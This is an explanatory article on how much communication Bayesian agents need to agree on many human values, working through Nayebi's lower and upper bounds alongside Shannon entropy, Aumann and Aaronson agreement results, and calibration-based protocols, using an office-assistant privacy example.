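# How much information is needed to align an AI with many human values

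## What is counted when an agent learns several values

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human intentions and values. A system that acts on several values needs information about each, which it may get from instructions, human ratings of its output or a longer exchange with its users. A small body of theory examines how much information this takes and whether the amount grows with the number of values. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posed the question in a general form in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), asking how long coordination between people and capable AI agents takes and when it is computationally feasible. The revised paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that in the worst case the communication required grows at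 least in proportion to the number of values, even for agents with unlimited computing power. Other theorists have counted different quantities and found different rates of growth, so interpreting each result requires knowing what was counted.

### Values and beliefs

A value, in this literature, is a function that scores states of the world. Nayebi writes it as f: S → [0, 1], where S is a finite set of D possible states and a higher score means a better state. Limiting scores to this range excludes no values, because one can rescale any real-valued function on a finite set to fit it. "Objective" means the same as "value", and M is the number of them. Nayebi's examples are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The definition doesn't cover why anyone holds a value or how to weigh values that score the same state differently.

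Suppose an office assistant receives ten kinds of request. Its user's privacy value is a function that maps each kind to 1 if it is fine to carry out and 0 if it is not. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such functions, and the assistant does not know which one is the user's.

The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate before any evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gives to the observation, then rescaling the results so they sum to 1. Suppose all 1,024 candidates start out equally likely, and the user says that forwarding a medical record is not fine. If the user never answers by mistake, this rules out half the candidates, and the remaining 512 each get probability 1/512. If the user clicks the wrong button one time in ten, the answer rules out no candidates. The 512 that fit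 the answer then share a total probability of 0.9, and the others share 0.1. In both cases, the posterior becomes the prior for the next observation.

### Bits and entropy

The unit for measuring such progress comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which uses the logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities as the measure of information. With base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. Picking out one of 32 equally likely teletype symbols takes five bits, and picking out one of 1,024 equally likely value functions takes ten. The assistant can therefore narrow 1,024 candidates to one with ten yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the list. Nine answers cannot guarantee this, whatever the questions, because they form only 512 different patterns.

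When the possibilities are not equally likely, Shannon's measure is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility. Entropy is zero only when one possibility is certain, and for n possibilities it is greatest, at log₂ n, when all of them are equally likely. Three candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of about 1.46 bits, a little under the 1.58 bits of three equally likely ones. A learner that first asks about the likeliest candidate is done half the time after one question and otherwise needs a second, which makes 1.5 questions on average. Entropy is a floor under that average.

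Now give the assistant five values to learn, each a function over the same ten kinds of request. If the values are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing another, there are 1,024⁵ = 2⁵⁰ equally likely combinations, and the assistant needs 50 bits. If the first value determines the other four by a rule that the assistant knows, it needs ten. Shannon gives the general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y:

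H(x, y) ≤ H(x) + H(y),

with equality only if x and y are independent. The left side is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the pair. He also gives the exact accounting, now known as the chain rule:

H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y | x).

The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about y once x is known. For M values, the sum has one term for each value, given all the earlier ones. Whether the total keeps growing with M depends on whether the later terms shrink towards zero.

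Many cases lie between full independence and full dependence. In one, each later value always matches the first on eight kinds of request and is independent of it on the other two, so it adds two bits. In another, the first value determines the rest through one of 16 equally likely rules, each giving a different result, but the assistant does not know which rule applies.

| How the values are related | Bits for five values | Bits for M values (M ≥ 2) |
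| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 50 | 10M |
| Each later value free on two kinds of request | 18 | 2M + 8 |
| First determines the rest, by one of 16 unknown rules | 14 | 14 |
| First determines the rest, by a known rule | 10 | 10 |

In the third case, the assistant needs four bits to learn the rule, and it needs them only once. Structure among values reduces the information a learner needs only if the learner's prior includes that structure. An assistant that wrongly treats the five values as independent will ask 50 questions, even though the last 40 answers follow from the first ten.

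If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, describing one exactly could take infinitely many bits, so theorists allow an error ε. Locating a score to within ε = 0.05 means picking the right one of ten intervals, each 0.1 wide, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Halving ε adds one bit, which is why log(1/ε) appears in results of this kind.

### Messages and samples

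Communication complexity, the field from which Nayebi takes his method, began with a model that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979. In the model, as *Communication Complexity* (2010) describes it, one player holds an input x, the other holds an input y, and both know a function f. They send each other bits until they both know f(x, y). For example, if x and y are numbers from 1 to 10 and f tests whether they are equal, the first player can send x in four bits, and the second can send back the answer in one more.

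Those five bits travel in two messages. A message is one transmission and may carry one bit or many, so the number of messages can differ greatly from the number of bits. The user of the office assistant could send all five value functions in a single message of 50 bits. Nayebi states his lower bounds in bits so that they hold however much the agents put in each message. He states his upper bounds in messages because the agents in one of his algorithms send exact real numbers, which may contain infinitely many bits. Comparing the lower and upper bounds therefore requires converting them to the same unit.

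Learning theory mostly counts samples. A sample is one observation, such as a human comparison of two outcomes or one simulated step of an environment, and often the learner cannot choose which one it gets. Suppose the assistant asks no questions and only watches requests arrive at random, seeing each time whether the user approves. If the ten kinds of request are equally likely, it needs about 29 requests on average to see all ten, because towards the end nearly every request is a repeat. The same privacy value therefore takes ten bits, one message or about 29 samples to learn, and the number of samples rises if the user sometimes gives the wrong answer.

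### Growth rates and worst cases

Theorists usually report how a resource requirement grows and leave out its exact size. The notation for this took its present form in Knuth's *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta* (1976), written partly because people were mistakenly using O for lower bounds. Knuth reads O(M) as "order at most" M, meaning that from some point on, the requirement stays below a constant times M. Ω(M) is "order at least" M, so the requirement stays above some positive constant times M. Θ(M), "order exactly" M, means both, possibly with different constants. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a running time of 10n³ − 20n² + 1 is Θ(n³), and when n is large, doubling n multiplies the time by about eight.

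Asymptotic notation drops the constants, so it leaves out much that a practitioner would like to know. Two of the cases in the table are Θ(1), meaning they do not grow with M. The other two, 10M and 2M + 8, are both Θ(M), although for 100 values they come to 1,000 bits and 208 bits. A proof that learning M values requires Ω(M) bits is therefore consistent with five values requiring five bits or five million bits.

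Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, links upper bounds with possibility results and lower bounds with impossibility results. To prove an upper bound, one only has to give a method and show how much communication it uses. A lower-bound proof has to cover every method the model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. The argument about nine answers and 512 patterns was a small lower-bound proof.

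Most lower bounds of this sort are also worst-case bounds. Nayebi proves that there exist functions, sets of states and priors for which any protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) needs at least the stated number of bits. So no protocol can stay below that number on every instance. The theorem doesn't establish how many instances need that many bits, or whether the values that people actually hold are among them.

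A problem can require far more communication in the worst case than in a typical one. Suppose two people each have a calendar of k days marked free or busy, and they want to know whether they have a free day in common. This problem is called set disjointness. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved a lower bound of Ω(k) bits for it, which *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) uses as the basis for most of its own lower bounds. The bound holds even if both people have unlimited computing power, share random coin tosses, and need to be right only two times in three. But if each person is free on a random half of the days, any given day suits both with probability 1/4. Going through the calendar day by day, they find a common free day after about four tries on average, whether k is 40 or 40 million. The hard calendars are the ones that share a single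 free day or none.

A worst-case bound on learning values leaves the same question open. Drawing a conclusion about human values from it also requires an argument that human values resemble the hard instances.

### Agents that compute without limit

An unbounded Bayesian agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and has no limits on computation. No person or machine is like this, but theorists use the idealization to separate the need for information from the need for computation, since real agents have both. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages and determine the result of perfect play, yet nobody has managed to compute it. A real player who knows the rules lacks only computation, so an unbounded agent could work out the result from the rules alone. If such an agent still has to exchange many bits before it can act on somebody's values, it lacks information that a faster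 computer would not supply.

Lower bounds for these unbounded agents also apply to real ones, because an unbounded agent can send the same messages as a bounded one. If unbounded agents need many bits on some instances, bounded agents need at least as many on the same instances. Upper bounds may not apply to real agents, because a short conversation between ideal agents may require calculations at every step that real agents cannot do. Nayebi therefore has a second model, in which agents have no explicit description of the values or of one another's beliefs. They learn about them only by evaluating single states and drawing samples, and he counts the time this takes.

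Ideal agents do not always need long conversations. Two of them could tell each other everything they know, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this might take a prohibitive amount of communication. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* treats the length of a conversation and the difficulty of its computations as separate questions. It shows that two agents who start from the same prior can, with high probability, agree within ε on the expected value of one quantity between 0 and 1 after exchanging order 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. A large lower bound for unbounded agents is informative partly because results like this show that such agents can sometimes solve a problem with little communication.

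In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi drew a practical rule from the idealization, saying that "we should avoid" whatever is already inefficient for cooperative, unbounded Bayesian agents. The theorem alone does not support a claim this strong. The rule follows if the instances that arise in practice are among the hard ones, but agents that meet only easy instances may need much less information.

### Values, states and dynamics

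So far the office assistant has lacked only knowledge of the user's values, but it could know those perfectly and still not know what to do. For example, it may have to decide whether to send the user's medical record to a relative. If it doesn't know whether the user minds relatives seeing the record, the unknown is the value. If it knows that the user minds unless the relative is a legal guardian, but not whether this relative is one, the unknown is the state of the world. If it knows the user's preference and the relative's legal status, but not whether the relative will pass the record on to others, the unknown is the dynamics, or how the world responds to actions.

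Entropy measures all three in the same way, but they need not grow with M at the same rate. Suppose the values are known and the state is one of 1,024 equally likely ones. Ten bits identify the state, and the agent can then compute the score on every value, whether there are five or five thousand. If each value instead depends on its own independent state of this kind, the agent needs ten bits per value. Nayebi's definitions allow for this because each value has its own set of states. His unbounded agents can all evaluate the scoring functions, but they differ in what they know about the state and in their starting priors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the person by contrast knows the reward function (the value to pursue) and the robot has to learn it.

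The unit a result uses tends to depend on what the agent doesn't know. Results on agreement count the bits or messages that agents exchange about states and beliefs, results on learning rewards from human judgements count judgements, and results on acting in an unfamiliar environment count simulated steps. Outside these models, an agent may face several kinds of unknowns at once. When the user tells the assistant not to send the record, the refusal may reflect how much the user cares about privacy or something the user knows about the relative, and the assistant cannot tell which from that one observation.

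## How Bayesian agents reach agreement on many objectives

Nayebi's model of alignment extends earlier work on how two agents come to agree about a single number. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents who start from the same prior and then learn different things must have equal estimates of an event's probability if their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* spells it out, means that Alice's estimate is p, Bob believes that Alice's estimate is p, Alice believes that Bob believes this, and so on without end. Two such agents cannot announce different estimates and keep them, because each announcement is evidence about what the speaker knows, and the listener has to update on it.

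Aumann's theorem gives no bound on how long agents take to agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if there are finitely many states, agents who keep announcing their estimates reach the same one after finitely many rounds, but their bound on the number of rounds depends on the number of states. Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, whatever the number of states. He had suspected that the conversation might have to be extremely long, which would have helped to explain why honest people still disagree.

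### One objective and a common prior

In the earlier example, an office assistant might send a medical record to the user's relative. The user knows whether the relative is a legal guardian (x = 1) or not (x = 0). The assistant knows whether the relative's email account is encrypted (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Both initially assign equal probability to the four combinations of x and y, and both know that sending the record scores f = (2x + y)/3 on privacy. Aaronson uses this function to show that even approximate agreement sometimes requires information to flow in both directions.

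An agent's knowledge partition groups the states into cells, each made up of states the agent cannot tell apart. Here, each of the user's cells contains the two states with the same x, and each of the assistant's contains the two states with the same y. Suppose the relative is a guardian with an unencrypted account, so the true score is 2/3.

| Stage | States the user thinks possible | User's estimate | States the assistant thinks possible | Assistant's estimate |
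| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Guardian, encrypted or not | 5/6 | Unencrypted, guardian or not | 1/3 |
| User sends 5/6 | Guardian, encrypted or not | 5/6 | Guardian, unencrypted | 2/3 |
| Assistant sends 2/3 | Guardian, unencrypted | 2/3 | Guardian, unencrypted | 2/3 |

The assistant can interpret the first message because it knows the user would have sent 5/6 for a guardian and 1/6 for anyone else. The message splits the assistant's cell in two, and the assistant discards the part that is inconsistent with the message. The assistant's reply of 2/3 splits the user's cell in the same way, because the assistant would have sent 1 for an encrypted account.

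This only works if each agent knows the other's partition. Aaronson adopts the usual justification, which is that a full description of the state includes what everyone knows in it. He admits the odd consequence that an agent whose brain stores n bits would have to reason about all the possible contents of another n-bit brain as well as its own, and he leaves that puzzle unresolved.

The limit on the number of messages comes from an argument about random walks. A Bayesian cannot expect its own estimate to rise or fall on average, since it would already have adjusted for any predictable change. So while the two agents disagree by more than ε, each estimate follows an unbiased random walk with steps of roughly ε. The estimate always stays between 0 and 1, and such a walk takes about 1/ε² steps to reach 0 or 1.

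To make the argument exact, Aaronson tracks the average of the squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. Let A be the estimate that one agent sends and B the other agent's estimate after hearing it. Then

mean of B² − mean of A² = mean of (B − A)².

In the example, the user's opening estimate is 1/6 in two of the states and 5/6 in the other two, so its mean square is 13/36. After the first message the assistant knows the score exactly, so its estimate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with a mean square of 14/36. The two estimates differ by 1/6 in every state, so their mean squared difference is 1/36, which equals the gap between the mean squares. More generally, if the estimates are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, their mean squared difference is greater than δε², and each message raises the mean square by more than that amount. Since a squared estimate never exceeds 1,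 this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages.

These messages are exact real numbers, so Aaronson also gives a protocol with two-bit messages. Both agents calculate what an imagined observer who knows only the conversation would estimate. An agent sends "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the observer's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still O(1/(δε²)), but the proof gives a constant of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, this guarantees agreement within about three million messages.

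### What agreement leaves open

The communication needed for agreement does not depend on the number of states, because the agents only have to match each other's estimates. By contrast, Aaronson notes that for a random function of two n-bit inputs, two parties need to exchange on the order of n bits to approximate its value to within 1/10. If the score in the privacy example were instead 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they are the same, the user, knowing only x, would estimate 1/2, and so would the assistant, knowing only y. They would agree before either sent a message, even though together they know whether the score is 0 or 1. Any theory that models alignment as agreement has to deal with cases like this, in which the agents agree without learning anything from each other.

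The guarantee's probability, 1 − δ, comes from the agents' own prior, so the theorem establishes that both agents start the conversation expecting to agree. They may fail to agree more often if the world often produces states that the prior treats as very unlikely. Aaronson also counts communication only until the agents first agree, and a later message can make them disagree again. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) therefore defines a stronger condition, lasting agreement, under which continuing the protocol forever could not change the action that any agent reports as best.

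Aaronson's lower bound on communication is far below his upper bound. He gives each agent a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ and asks them to agree on the sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that sends t bits can sort its possible numbers into at most 2ᵗ groups, and within each group the other agent's estimate is close enough for only a small share of the numbers. The chance of agreeing is therefore at most 4ε·2ᵗ, so each agent must send at least order log(1/ε) bits. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is two bits each.

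Part of the gap arises because agents announce their full estimates. Aaronson constructs a case in which agents who do this need almost 1/ε² messages, because every message that settles one disagreement creates another of the same size. In the same case, agents who deliberately add noise to what they reveal need only two messages, whose length does not depend on ε. He leaves open whether some problem requires every protocol to use a number of bits polynomial in 1/ε.

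### Many objectives and separate priors

Nayebi generalizes this set-up in a framework called ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives fⱼ: Sⱼ → [0, 1], each with its own set of Dⱼ states. Each agent i has its own prior over Sⱼ and its own knowledge partition Πⱼⁱ. The agents broadcast messages, and each message may refine the partitions. They have reached agreement after T rounds if, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

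Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ | Πⱼⁱ] − Eₖ[fⱼ | Πⱼᵏ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ.

Here Eᵢ is the expectation under agent i's prior, and the partitions are the ones the agents hold after round T. The condition requires that any two agents' estimates of how well the actual state scores on each objective are probably close. The agents need not agree on how to weigh one objective against another.

The prior distance ν measures how far two agents are from having a common prior. If each has a single prior, ν is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between their probabilities. If the user assigns probability 0.9 to the relative being a guardian and the assistant assigns 0.6, they differ by 0.3 on "guardian" and by 0.3 on "not a guardian", so ν = 0.6. ν is zero only if a common prior exists.

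Nayebi maps the framework onto current training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human ratings and then train an AI system to score well on it. The agents are human raters and AI systems. Their messages are comparisons between two outputs, ratings on a scale and safety flags. A state is a prompt and a record of what the AI system did, including its use of tools. Agreement corresponds to a reward model consistent with the raters' judgements.

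One important mismatch in this mapping is that a reward model has to learn the raters' values, whereas Nayebi's unbounded agents can already evaluate every fⱼ and have private information only about the state. To represent a value the AI system has not learned, one has to make it part of the state.

For the assistant with ten kinds of request and 1,024 candidate privacy functions, a state could pair the incoming request with the function v that describes this user. The known objective is then f(request, v) = v(request), and the user's partition reveals v while the assistant's does not. This encoding is legitimate, and it gives the user a natural advantage because nothing the assistant sends can change what the user knows about v. But it turns ten requests into 10,240 states, so an upper bound that grows with the number of states will be large, even though the user could describe v completely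 in ten bits.

### Reaching a common prior

Aaronson's argument requires a common prior, so Nayebi's algorithm first has the agents reach one. For each objective in turn, the agents exchange messages and refine their partitions, checking after each round whether a single prior would account for everyone's current beliefs. Once such a prior exists, they run Aaronson's protocol.

Talking can produce a common prior without any agent having to swap its own prior for another. A common prior in this sense is any distribution that yields each agent's current beliefs when conditioned on what that agent knows. Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet worked out in 2012 when such a distribution exists, and the four states of the medical-record example are enough to show how their condition works.

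If the user still thinks all four states are equally likely, but the assistant believes that guardians tend to encrypt their email, the two have no common prior. Suppose the assistant gives probability 0.4 to "guardian, encrypted" and to "not a guardian, unencrypted", and 0.1 to each of the others. We can go round the four states in a loop, changing one fact at a time, and multiply the odds between neighbouring states, taking each from the agent who cannot tell the two apart. The user's two steps each have odds of 1 and the assistant's two steps each have odds of 1/4, so the product is 1/16. With a common prior, the product would be exactly 1, because every state's probability would appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator.

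The user then announces an estimate, which reveals x. The assistant now knows the state and has no odds left to contribute, so there is no loop and no condition to violate. A uniform prior fits what both agents currently believe. The assistant still holds its opinion about guardians and encryption, but that opinion no longer affects any of its estimates.

Nayebi (2025) bounds the number of messages by counting how often the agents' partitions can split. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times before every state has its own cell, so N agents can produce order ND splits in total. At that point every agent knows the state, and any prior is a common prior. If the agents' communication network is a ring, information may need order N messages to get from one agent to another. Multiplying the number of splits by the number of messages per split gives O(N²D) messages per objective.

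The count relies on the claim that agents who disagree will, within order N messages, receive one that surprises somebody and splits a cell. With a common prior this follows from Aumann's theorem, but without one it can fail. Suppose the user and the assistant have no evidence about whether the relative is a guardian. They start at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each knows the other's prior. However often they repeat these numbers, no cell splits, because they would announce the same numbers whether or not the relative is a guardian. A common prior would rule this case out, since it would give them both the same probability. The upper bound therefore needs an extra condition, for example that the agents' combined private knowledge identifies the state and that their messages reveal this knowledge. The condition is plausible when the agents disagree about what the user values, because the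 user knows that, but it may not hold when they disagree about facts that none of them has observed.

### Adding up the messages

Once the agents have a common prior, Nayebi uses Aaronson's result for N agents to count the remaining messages. He puts the number needed for every pair to agree at O(Ng²/(δε)²), where g is the length of the longest path that information has to travel through the network. In the worst case g is of order N, which gives N³/(δε)². This count lets each pair fail with probability δ. To keep the chance that any of the fewer than N² pairs fails below δ, each pair may fail with probability at most δ/N². Replacing δ by δ/N² multiplies the count by N⁴, giving N⁷/(δε)² for one objective.

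The same reasoning covers several objectives. If five objectives each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of them fails could be as high as 0.5. To keep it at 0.1 in total, the agents must hold each objective to 0.02. With M objectives, δ becomes δ/M, which multiplies the count for each objective by M². There are M objectives to get through, so the total for this part is M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Adding the messages spent on finding common priors gives Nayebi's upper bound for unbounded agents:

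T = O( MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) ).

Here D is the size of the largest state set and ε is the smallest tolerance. The bound stays the same if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low".

The bound doesn't need to grow with the cube of M, the number of objectives. In Aaronson's theorem for N agents, the number of messages is O(Ng²/(δε²)), whereas Nayebi's derivation squares δ. Because δ is less than 1, squaring it makes the bound larger, so the published bound is valid but loose. With Aaronson's form, splitting δ among the pairs of agents multiplies the bound by N², and splitting it among the objectives multiplies it by M. The second term then becomes M²N⁵/(ε²δ). For two agents, five objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this reduces the term from 160 million messages to 800,000.

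Even the quadratic growth in M depends on how success is defined. The agreement criterion gives each objective its own failure probability δⱼ. If the user accepts a 10% chance of failure on each objective, that 10% doesn't have to be divided by M, and the count is M times the count for one objective. Nayebi's lower bound also grows linearly with M in the worst case, so any faster growth in this part of the upper bound comes from requiring all the objectives to succeed together.

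The amount of communication the algorithm requires grows at least linearly with the number of objectives, because it takes them one at a time and starts each conversation afresh. Even if the office assistant's other four values followed from the first by a known rule, the agents would still hold five conversations. The upper bound shows how much communication is enough for agreement on M objectives, given the extra condition on what the agents know. Values that have something in common might need much less.

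### Agreement without priors

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) drop the common prior in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. Their example is a doctor and a predictive model that see different information about the same patients. Each day, they take turns predicting the outcome of a new case until their predictions are close, and then both see the true outcome. The theory requires calibration instead of Bayesian rationality. For example, on the days when a party predicts 0.7, the outcomes must average 0.7, and this must still hold when counting only the days on which the other party had just made a particular prediction. An algorithm can convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets this condition without knowing how the cases arise. The human must also meet it, which is a weaker assumption about people than perfect rationality.

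If both parties are calibrated in this way, over a long enough run of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's limit for ideal Bayesians. Longer conversations also improve accuracy more, because the squared error of the predictions falls as the parties talk.

Collina and colleagues prove a result for d quantities at once, which could be the scores of an outcome on d values, although Nayebi's comparison of frameworks lists theirs as unable to handle multiple objectives. With d quantities, agreement takes d/(ε²δ) rounds. For Bayesians, this number follows from Aaronson's argument, because the mean squares of the d estimates add up to at most d, and each message still raises the sum by more than δε² as long as any quantity is in dispute.

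This bound can't be compared directly with those that grow with the square or cube of M, because the units differ. In the protocol of Collina and colleagues, each message is a list of d numbers, so the parties send d²/(ε²δ) numbers in all. Two agents who use Aaronson's protocol on M objectives in turn, with δ split among them, need M/(ε²δ) one-number messages for each objective. They therefore send M²/(ε²δ) numbers in all, which is the same total when d = M.

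If the parties only need to agree on what to do, the limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of quantities. The doctor now has a set of possible treatments and a utility function that assigns each treatment a score between 0 and 1, given the d outcomes. Each party states the treatment it thinks best, and they stop when each regards the other's suggestion as within ε of its own favourite. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, because each round raises the utility of the suggested treatment, which cannot exceed 1 however large d is. For ε = δ = 0.1, agreeing on five quantities may take 5,000 rounds and agreeing on fifty may take 50,000, while agreeing on a treatment takes at most 100 in both cases. If there are 16 treatments, each message is only four bits long.

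In this setting, many objectives need no more conversation than one, but the assumptions are strong. Both parties know the utility function, which already settles how the objectives trade off, so they are uncertain only about outcomes. They may still disagree about all d quantities, provided the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. However, the number of days over which the parties must be calibrated grows polynomially with d. Two Bayesians with a correct common prior don't need those days because they are calibrated from the start.

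The growth is also slower than in Nayebi's bound when there are more than two parties. For n parties and one quantity, 2n/(ε²δ) rounds are enough if one central party is calibrated with respect to each of the others and each of them is calibrated with respect to it. In a group of raters and one AI system, the AI system could be the central party.

A 2026 successor by Collina and others aims to address the problem of agents who agree without having learned anything. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) says that in the successor's protocols, the two parties never share their raw information, yet their predictions compete with a restricted class of rules that can use both parties' information. This excludes an empty agreement at 1/2 only if the class contains a rule that does better, such as one that checks whether x and y differ.

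The daily protocol is harder to apply to human values than to the medical example. The doctor and the model both find out how the patient fared, which they need to know to become calibrated. When the question is whether an action respected the user's privacy, the only observable outcome may be the user's own verdict, so the assistant has to collect these verdicts over many days before the guarantee applies.

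## The worst-case construction that makes cost grow with the number of values

The protocols described so far establish how much communication is enough for agreement. Nayebi also asks how much is necessary, and answers with a lower bound that covers every protocol, including those that use random coin tosses. According to his Proposition 1, there exist functions fⱼ, sets of states Sⱼ and priors for which N agents have to exchange

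Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits

to reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement on M objectives. Unlike his upper bound, this one does not contain D, the number of states.

The factor M, which is the one that concerns human values, holds, but the argument for it needs an extra step. The factor N² does not follow from the proof Nayebi first published in 2025, because a simple protocol has a lower cost on the instances he constructs. With two agents, such as one person and one AI system, this does not change how the cost grows with M.

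### Private integers

The construction extends the two-agent sum that Aaronson used for his own lower bound. For each objective, every agent privately receives an integer, drawn uniformly from a range of 2ⁿ consecutive integers. The score is the sum of the agents' integers, scaled down:

f = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

A second objective has the same form but uses new integers, and so on up to M.

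All the agents know the function and start from the same uniform prior, so they agree about what is good and know how to score a state. The only information each agent lacks is the other agents' integers.

Suppose the office assistant is about to send a file to someone outside the company. The user knows how harmless the contents are (x₁), and the assistant knows how secure the recipient's account is (x₂), both on a scale from 1 to 128. Here n is 7, and the privacy score is (x₁ + x₂)/256. If the user's number is 100, the user expects the assistant's to be 64.5, the middle of the range, and estimates the score at 0.64. If the assistant's number is 20, it makes the same assumption about the user's number and estimates the score at 0.33. Because their estimates differ, they have to communicate.

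### The bits needed for one value

If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the two estimates must be within 0.01 of each other at least 95% of the time. Raising either integer by one step adds 1/256 to the score, so the estimates may differ by at most 2.56 steps.

Suppose the assistant's integer is fixed and the user sends t bits during the conversation. The user's 128 possible integers then fall into at most 2ᵗ groups, where all the integers in a group lead to the same conversation. Within a group, the assistant's estimate stays the same because it has received the same messages, but the user's estimate rises by one step whenever the user's integer does. The two estimates can therefore agree only if the user's integer lies within 2.56 steps of one particular point. That window is 5.12 steps wide and contains at most six integers.

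Four bits give 16 groups, so the agents can agree for at most 96 of the 128 integers, or 75%. To reach 95%, the user must send at least five bits. The same count applies to the assistant's integer, so the assistant must also send at least five bits.

For large n, the same count gives Aaronson's limit of 4ε·2ᵗ on the chance of agreement. This must be at least 1 − δ, so

t ≥ log₂( (1 − δ) / 4ε ),

which is 4.57 in the example. Nayebi's published proof has 2ε where this formula has 4ε. It allows for a window of width ε, but one estimate can be too high or too low by ε, so the window is 2ε wide. His formula gives 5.57, and hence a minimum of six bits, which is one too many. If the assistant has already revealed its integer, the user can send the first five binary digits of the other one, which narrows it down to four neighbouring integers. The assistant then guesses the middle of the four and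 is off by at most 1.5 steps. The slip changes the count by one bit per agent and leaves the growth rate alone.

The number of digits in the integers hardly changes how much the user must send. Even if each integer had a thousand binary digits, the user would need to send only the first few, because the rest barely affect the score. As with Aaronson's upper bound, the amount of communication needed does not depend on how much each agent knows.

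### Why the costs add up

Nayebi obtains the factor M by multiplying the lower bound on communication for one objective by the number of objectives. This is valid here because the integers are independent, and the proof uses Shannon's rule for joint entropy. Multiplying lower bounds isn't always valid, because a protocol may handle several objectives in one conversation, and for some problems this takes less communication than handling them separately.

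Take M objectives and hold all of the assistant's integers fixed. Before the conversation, each of the user's integers has an entropy of n bits, so together they have Mn. Consider what the assistant may still not know about one of them afterwards, if the two have reached agreement:

- With probability at least 0.95, the integer lies in a window that covers a share 4ε = 0.04 of the range. Its entropy is then at most n − log₂ 25, or n − 4.64 bits.
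- Otherwise it may lie anywhere, with an entropy of at most n bits.
- Whether it lies in the window is itself uncertain, which adds at most 0.29 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05.

Weighting the first two cases by their probabilities and adding the 0.29 bits gives at most n − 4.1 bits. By Shannon's rule, the user's integers together have at most M(n − 4.1) bits of uncertainty left after the conversation, so the conversation has removed at least 4.1M bits. A user who sends t bits can remove at most t bits of uncertainty, so t is at least 4.1M.

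The figure is 4.1 here, compared with 4.57 for a single value, because agents who deal with many values together can communicate slightly less per value. For example, they can leave 5% of the values unsettled and exchange no information about those. They cannot reduce the figure any further, and the total grows in proportion to M.

A simple protocol comes close to this minimum. Each agent sends the first six binary digits of each of its integers, which always brings the estimates within 0.01.

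| Values | Least that each agent must send | Enough if each sends leading digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| 5 | 21 bits | 30 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 million bits (0.52 megabytes) | 6 million bits (0.75 megabytes) |

These are small amounts of data. In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a post that summarizes the paper, Nayebi writes that brain-machine interfaces, which Elon Musk has suggested as a means of alignment, would run into the same barrier. The bound does apply to them, as it does to any channel, but a person who could convey only ten bits per second would send the six million bits in about a week, so even a million values would be feasible on these instances. The proof shows that the communication required rises steadily with M, but it becomes prohibitive only when M is very large.

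Nayebi sets ε to the smallest tolerance among the objectives, but an objective with a looser tolerance needs fewer bits. Suppose nine values have a tolerance of 0.1 and one has a tolerance of 0.001. If the values are handled one at a time, the user must supply at least two bits for each of the nine and eight for the strict one, for a total of 26. Applying the strictest tolerance to all ten would give 80. The lower bounds add up to the sum of log(1/εⱼ) over all objectives, which equals M log(1/ε) only when all the tolerances are the same.

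### Values that depend on the same facts

In the 2025 proof, Nayebi places the integers for different objectives in separate ranges. With n = 7, those for the first objective run from 1 to 128, those for the second from 129 to 256, and so on. This separation doesn't increase the number of bits needed, although he calls it crucial. If the user's second integer were always the first plus 128, the ranges would still be separate, but the bits that settle the first objective would also settle the second. Shifting the ranges also pushes the scores for the second objective above 1, outside the range that the AAAI version requires. Without the shift, two agents' scores always lie between 0 and 1, and the proof works as long as the integers are independent.

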